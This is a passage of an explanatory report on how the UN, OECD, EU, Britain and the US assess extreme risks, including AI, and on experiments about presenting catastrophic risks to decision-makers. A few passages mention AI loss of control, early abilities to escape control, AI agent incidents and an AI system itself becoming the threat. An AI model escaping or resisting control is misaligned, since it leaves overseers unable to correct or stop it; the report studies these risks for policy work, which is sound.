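### The UN's search for hazards that escalate

The UN's disaster office and the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations, assessed hazards from an existing list of 302. The Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) reports that ten of them, including geological, biological, technological and social hazards, could escalate into a global catastrophe. The researchers drew on published studies, a survey of experts and further consultations. A summary of the report by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk names climate change and AI in addition to the ten.

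The test was whether a hazard could cause a global catastrophe when combined with people's exposure and vulnerability to it. A hazard can meet this test without having caused a catastrophe before, so the test suits AI better than a count of past deaths does.

A national government could add the same step before it writes its scenarios. British officials could check whether each of the 87 risks in their register could escalate beyond the scenario they intend to score, and write a second scenario for those that could. If the share were the same as in the UN's list, they would need about three extra scenarios. This would help with pandemics but would not identify loss of control of AI, because it covers only risks already in the register. The UN's researchers had to name AI separately.

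The UNDRR and the International Science Council followed up the note by commissioning a longer review of global catastrophic and existential risk, but neither body can require governments to prepare for these risks.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also advises governments on managing critical risks. In a 2014 recommendation, its members agreed to consider all kinds of hazard, including those that cross borders, and to look for new ones. The OECD's framework for emerging critical risks continues that work. Such advice can help a government decide who should look for new dangers and who should act on them. But the recommendation is not legally binding, and a government could follow it and still decide that an AI catastrophe is too speculative to assess.

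### Assessments that cover only AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, is the broadest official review of evidence about general-purpose AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led more than 100 experts in writing it, with advisers from over 30 countries. The report divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Its purpose is to summarise the evidence, and it does not recommend particular policies.

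They treat loss of control as a malfunction and report that experts disagree greatly about how likely it is. They judged that AI systems showed early signs of some of the abilities involved, but not at a level that would let the systems escape control. They wrote this before the incidents with AI agents in summer 2026.

On biological weapons, they report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. This is evidence of what the companies feared and did, but a national risk assessor would still have to estimate the chance of an attack and the number of people it might kill.

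Britain's AI Security Institute provides the report's support staff. The British government therefore helps publish a detailed account of AI risks for the world, while its science department keeps its own AI risk register private.

The European Union requires more from companies. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning serious risks that such models could spread widely through society. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. The code names four systemic risks that every developer who signs it must assess:

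- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

Two of these are the dangers that national registers most often leave out or describe only in mild forms. Developers must estimate both the probability and the severity of the harm, but they can use words, numbers or a risk matrix. The code's examples include a grid with "unlikely" on one axis and "high" on the other. A developer could therefore comply by using a grid that has the same faults as a national risk matrix.

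Under the code, each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, based mainly on what its models can do, and must not go ahead with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. The code doesn't set a death toll or a maximum probability. Criteria based on abilities are easier to check than a forecast of deaths, because testers can measure whether a model helps people with a laboratory task. But companies have a financial interest in setting criteria that their next model will meet.

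OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act, which gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Whether inclusion changed any decision

The table compares these assessments with Britain's register.

| Assessment | Horizon | Probabilities | Treatment of extremes | Duty to act |
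|---|---|---|---|---|
| British register | Two or five years | Five bands | Excludes highly unlikely versions | The responsible department must prepare |
| US Act and RAND assessment | 30 years | Required by Congress, but RAND gave none for AI or pandemics | The main subject | A response strategy with no deadline |
| UN briefing note | – | Not the test for selection | Selects hazards that could escalate worldwide | None |
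| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Mainly current evidence and the next few years | No overall estimate | Covers loss of control and biological weapons | None |
| EU code of practice | From development until after release | Developers choose numbers or words | Names the risks but sets no death toll | Developers who sign must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable |

The duty to act is strongest when the assessor also controls the source of the danger. The EU code is the most likely of the four newer assessments to change a decision directly, because the companies it covers can delay a model they consider too dangerous, whereas FEMA cannot order anyone to do so.

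It is harder to find a decision that the code changed. Anthropic introduced stricter protection against biological misuse for a new model in May 2025, under its own policy, two months before the Commission published the code. The company may have expected regulation, but it did not need the code to make that choice. Better evidence of the code's influence would be a developer that changed or withheld a model after the Commission rejected its assessment.

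There is even less evidence that the American assessment had an effect. The assessment Congress received describes AI and engineered pathogens as possible causes of global catastrophe, which is more than British officials have published. But no budget, safeguard or emergency plan is publicly known to have changed because of it. It may have influenced officials in private, and two years is a short time for a government to respond. The strategy that Congress ordered would be a clearer test, because officials would have to decide how much food, water and medical care to provide when most of the usual systems have failed.

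## Experiments on presenting extreme risks to decision-makers

Even when an official report includes an extreme risk, readers can badly misjudge how serious it is. Psychologists have tested how well people understand risks presented as grids, words, percentages and death tolls, and a few have studied messages about AI catastrophe. Most subjects were students or members of the public, so the results are only indirect evidence about ministers and officials.

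### How people read a risk matrix

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people in the UK, based on the British register's grid. Participants were randomly assigned to see two invented flood risks either on one of several grids or in a short text. They then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which risk's likelihood had fallen the most.

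In the second experiment, with 1,273 people, half saw scores labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each step meant a fivefold increase. People with the ordinary labels answered 7.6 of the 18 questions correctly on average, and people with the new labels answered 10.4. The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for such a small change. The new labels let people read some answers off the axis, but most of the improvement remained when the researchers excluded those questions.

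Suppose one risk scores 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact, and another scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact. With the ordinary labels, they look about equally serious. With the new labels, a reader can multiply likelihood by impact, get 625 (125 × 5) for the first and 3,125 (5 × 625) for the second, and see that the second is five times as serious.

Sutherland and colleagues also tried a grid whose cells grow larger towards the top right. In the first experiment, people who saw it scored slightly higher than people who read the text (7.8 against 7.2), but neither experiment showed a significant improvement over an ordinary grid. Sutherland and Protopopescu report in *Which risk should I fix?* that the British government used this shape in its 2020 register. Scores in the current register still run from 1 to 5, so officials have not adopted the change that helped most.

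New labels would not fix the open-ended top band, and Sutherland and colleagues warn that such specific numbers can make a rough assessment look precise.

It is less clear that the new labels would help officials. People who already knew risk matrices did comparatively well with the ordinary design, and the researchers recommend training experienced users before changing it. But experts can also misread logarithmic scales. The researchers cite a survey in which 93% of professional ecologists correctly read graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% correctly read graphs with logarithmic ones. *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments* (Ryan and Evers, 2021) found that the public has trouble with them too.

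### Words and small probabilities

Describing a risk in words instead of on a grid does not prevent misunderstandings. Sutherland and colleagues note that intelligence analysts have taken the phrase "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

In a study published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues tested how members of the public in 24 countries interpret the probability terms used by the UN's climate panel. The panel defines each term, so that "very unlikely" means a chance of less than 10%. Readers tended to interpret the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations matched the panel's definitions better when the numerical range appeared beside the term. Any government could easily add these ranges to its own assessments.

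That finding only partly applies to catastrophes. The panel's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so it would apply equally to a chance of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in a billion. Experiments on "low" chances of a large loss also often use much higher probabilities. *Effects of icon arrays to communicate risk* (Price, Carlock and colleagues, 2022) compared percentages with grids of small symbols for chances between 5% and 25%.

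Sutherland and colleagues cite evidence that more people misjudge which of two risks is larger when the fractions have different denominators, such as "1 in 500" and "1 in 100", than when the denominators are the same. They therefore expressed every chance out of 500 in their second experiment. An assessor comparing chances of 1 in 3,300 and 1 in 100,000 could write them as about 30 in 100,000 and 1 in 100,000.

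### Numbers of deaths

In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked students to judge aid programmes that would provide clean water to Rwandan refugees. The students favoured saving 4,500 lives in a camp of 11,000 over saving the same number in a camp of 250,000. They seem to have responded more to the share of the camp saved, 41% against 2%, than to the number of lives. Slovic calls this loss of feeling for large numbers "psychophysical numbing". A minister affected by it might feel little difference between a pandemic that kills 200,000 people and one that kills seven million, even if the risk assessment gives both figures.

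In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The researchers then asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% dying and extinction. People should choose the first if they care mainly about the number of victims, and the second if they care mainly about losing humanity's whole future.

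The researchers also varied the question. The table shows what share of the people who gave the obvious ranking considered the second step worse.

| Version of the question | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
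| Survivors' descendants have a very long, happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

A government that follows the public's first reaction would therefore have little reason to treat extinction separately, because assessing a pandemic that killed most of its people would cover most of what they fear. Adding one passage about the long-term future doubled the share in both public samples, so an official who includes such a passage is making a moral argument as well as supplying information.

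People may also keep their priorities when their other beliefs change. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's "very highest priority". But when 251 others ranked it against seven other goals, it came sixth on average, below health care and education and above transport and preventing car crashes.

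Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. They asked half the participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, then asked everyone the same question about extinction. The median answer for extinction was 9.5% among those who had considered the city first and 20% among the rest, but both groups divided resources between preventing extinction and addressing ordinary social problems in nearly the same way.

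In another experiment, with 568 people, one group spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its harm. Most of them could do it by the end, but they gave extinction no higher priority than the untrained group did. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, lower than the untrained group's 12%.

This result is a reason to doubt that a table of expected deaths will change what people want. But the participants compared extinction with schools and hospitals, while officials who write a risk register compare one hazard with another. The researchers also didn't give the participants an expert's estimate of the risk.

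### Evidence about officials and politicians

Few experimenters have tested politicians. In 2018 Lior Sheffer and colleagues reported experiments on elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. In one, based on a well-known problem, the politicians chose between a safe and a risky response to a deadly disease. Their choices depended strongly on whether the options were worded as lives saved or as deaths, although the numbers were the same. Politicians do not seem immune to the effects that researchers find in the public.

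No published experiment seems to have shown officials the same global catastrophe in different formats and then asked them to decide what to do about it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, which describe officials' opinions but cannot show what would change them. A government could run such an experiment cheaply by giving officials on a training course different versions of the same risk register entry and asking them to divide a budget.

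### Formats that researchers have proposed

In 2018 Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger proposed a six-colour scale for global catastrophic and existential risks. They modelled it on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to describe the danger from an asteroid. The colour depends mainly on the chance of the catastrophe over the next century, and assessors can adjust it for severity and other factors. Turchin and Denkenberger rated AI red, synthetic biology and nuclear war orange, natural pandemics yellow and asteroids green.

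A colour is easy to remember and doesn't suggest false precision. Nobody appears to have tested this scale, but experiments on other uses of colour give reasons for caution. Sutherland and Protopopescu found that people were biased towards measures that changed a risk's colour on a matrix, and that people who were good with numbers showed the most bias. If orange became red at 10%, for example, cutting a risk from 11% to 9% would change its colour, while cutting it from 9% to 2% might not. Matzen (2025), in *Transparent Risks Revisited*, found evidence that people perceive darker colours as more dangerous, so the choice of shade could also affect how dangerous a risk seems.

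Boyd and Wilson suggest showing expected losses in a treemap, a chart in which each rectangle's area represents a quantity. They sketched one for disasters since 2000. Covid-19 fills nearly all of it, because even the official count of Covid-19 deaths is about 95% of all disaster deaths in the period.

People tend to underestimate differences in area. The psychologist S. S. Stevens found that perceived area grows roughly as actual area to the power of 0.7, so a rectangle 35 times larger looks only about 12 times larger. An area chart is still much better than a matrix on which two disasters that far apart look identical. *Let's Gamble*, by Bancilhon, Liu and Ottley, compared charts in a gambling game and found that people took more gambles when the areas of circles or triangles showed the odds, which is a reason to test an area chart on its intended readers before relying on it.

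A treemap of past deaths can use real counts, but one that includes AI needs an estimated probability. If the estimate is ten times too high, the AI rectangle will be ten times too large, and the chart won't show that it is less certain than the one for earthquakes. Boyd and Wilson's other proposal, a free interactive tool, could reduce this problem. People would change assumptions such as the time horizon and see how the ranking changed, and officials would learn which assumptions the public accepts. Some parts would be for experts and others for everyone. In their summary, Boyd and Wilson report no trial of the chart or the tool.

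The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), written for American policymakers, instead describes risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. For an AI-assisted cyber attack, these are the attacker's intentions and abilities, the weaknesses in the target's systems, and the damage. The formula fits loss of control over AI less well because, as the federation acknowledges, weak oversight could allow the AI system itself to become the threat.

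The Federation of American Scientists gives no numbers to multiply, so its formula serves as a checklist. It also asks readers to consider whether a proposal treats AI as a "mirage", a "normal technology" or an "autonomous power". It then recommends that policymakers ask five questions: who or what the relevant actor is, what evidence the proposal relies on, what kind of risk it addresses, what evidence would change its supporters' minds, and whether that evidence will arrive in time. These questions are easier to follow in the federation's shorter briefing, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*.

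The last two questions are the most useful for risks without a track record. An official who thinks AI systems are easy to shut down, for example, would have to say what test result would change that view and whether that result could come before a disaster. But an official who answered all five questions would still not know whether to spend more on AI or on floods. The federation reports no test of whether policymakers who use the questions make better decisions.

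### One risk in four forms

In a hypothetical example, assessors put the chance of an engineered pandemic in Britain at 0.1% over five years and expect that it would kill two million people. The table shows four ways to present this risk.

| Form | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Matrix cell | Likelihood 1, impact 5 |
| Expected deaths | 2,000 deaths over five years |
| Range with stated confidence | A 0.01% to 0.5% chance over five years of a pandemic that kills between 300,000 and seven million people. Confidence is low because the figures rest on expert judgement. |
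| Narrative scenario | Hospitals in three cities admit patients with the same severe pneumonia. A week later, a laboratory finds that somebody has altered the virus. By the third month, a quarter of nurses are absent, shops are rationing food and there is still no vaccine. |

A reader can use the matrix cell to quickly compare the pandemic with every other risk in the register. But an equally likely industrial accident that killed 1,500 people would go in the same cell, although its expected loss is only 1.5 deaths.

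The figure of 2,000 expected deaths makes that difference obvious. The Treasury can also use it to work out that, at £2 million per death, removing the risk completely would be worth about £4 billion. However, a reader can't tell from the figure whether the hazard is this pandemic or one that reliably kills 400 people every year. Hospitals can cope with 400 deaths a year, but the pandemic would probably kill nobody for centuries and then overwhelm them.

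The range shows how little the assessors know. Multiplying the two lowest figures gives 30 expected deaths, and multiplying the two highest gives 35,000. Departments can quote whichever end supports the budget they want. Officials may also fear that a range will make them look incompetent. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported in 2020 that giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly in experiments with 5,780 people. But those experiments used figures such as unemployment, whose ranges are far narrower.

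Of these forms, only the scenario can show a health minister what would fail and in what order. It doesn't indicate how likely the events are, and its details may make them seem more likely. Stories are not always more persuasive, though. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,654 people in which letters from an imagined person or child in the future did not increase support for climate policy any more than a factual report did. The letters also had no significant effect on donations.

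An official could print all four forms on one page, since each supplies something the others lack. Researchers would need an experiment to find out whether readers would combine them or remember only the story.

### Alarm, fatalism and distraction

One objection to publishing extreme scenarios is that they will frighten people. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed some participants five headlines about AI and compared their answers with those of participants who saw none. In two of the experiments, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which is a noticeable change but far from panic.

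Longer exposure may have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people at a Harvard discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe loss of human power from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. No self-described expert raised theirs. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no control group, so the results are weak evidence of how the public would react to a government report.

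A warning can also reduce trust without helping people decide what to do. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested warnings about AI health advice on 500 people. The warnings lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale but didn't make people more confident about judging when to rely on the advice. Official warnings about catastrophe might have the same weakness if they give readers nothing to act on.

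Some campaigners fear that talk of extinction makes people stop listening. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them. They asked 1,063 Americans to choose the most and least compelling of 18 messages about AI. Respondents found messages about jobs most compelling and those about existential risk least compelling, with weapons of mass destruction in between. The test did not measure whether any message changed people's minds or made them give up. The psychological theory is also disputed, because a large replication project called Many Labs 4 could not reproduce one of its classic experiments.

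There is better evidence that frightening messages do not generally backfire. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers and found that such messages usually had a moderate effect in the intended direction, especially when they explained what people could do. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, fearful messages about AI raised perceived risk the most, but hopeful ones increased support for regulation more. People also do not seem fatalistic about extinction to begin with. Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans, and 92% thought that humanity could reduce the risk.

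A concrete event may persuade people more than an authority's warning. The polling firm Engagious (2026) found that a message citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, convinced liberals but not conservatives. In the next round, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and reported a "sizable persuasive effect". The incident was also becoming better known between the two rounds, which could explain part of the change. Support for AI policy may depend less on how a message is framed, since *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 American voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that support for oversight persisted across different question wordings.

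Critics also worry that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim. In their second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, this difference was just short of statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, but the difference was not significant. People also considered the immediate harms more likely than the existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

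These experiments measured people's opinions soon after they read a few headlines. The critics are also concerned about how governments divide money and staff, which no such experiment has tested. If a department asks its only two AI analysts to spend a month on a loss-of-control scenario, they can't work on fraud that month, however worried the public is about it.
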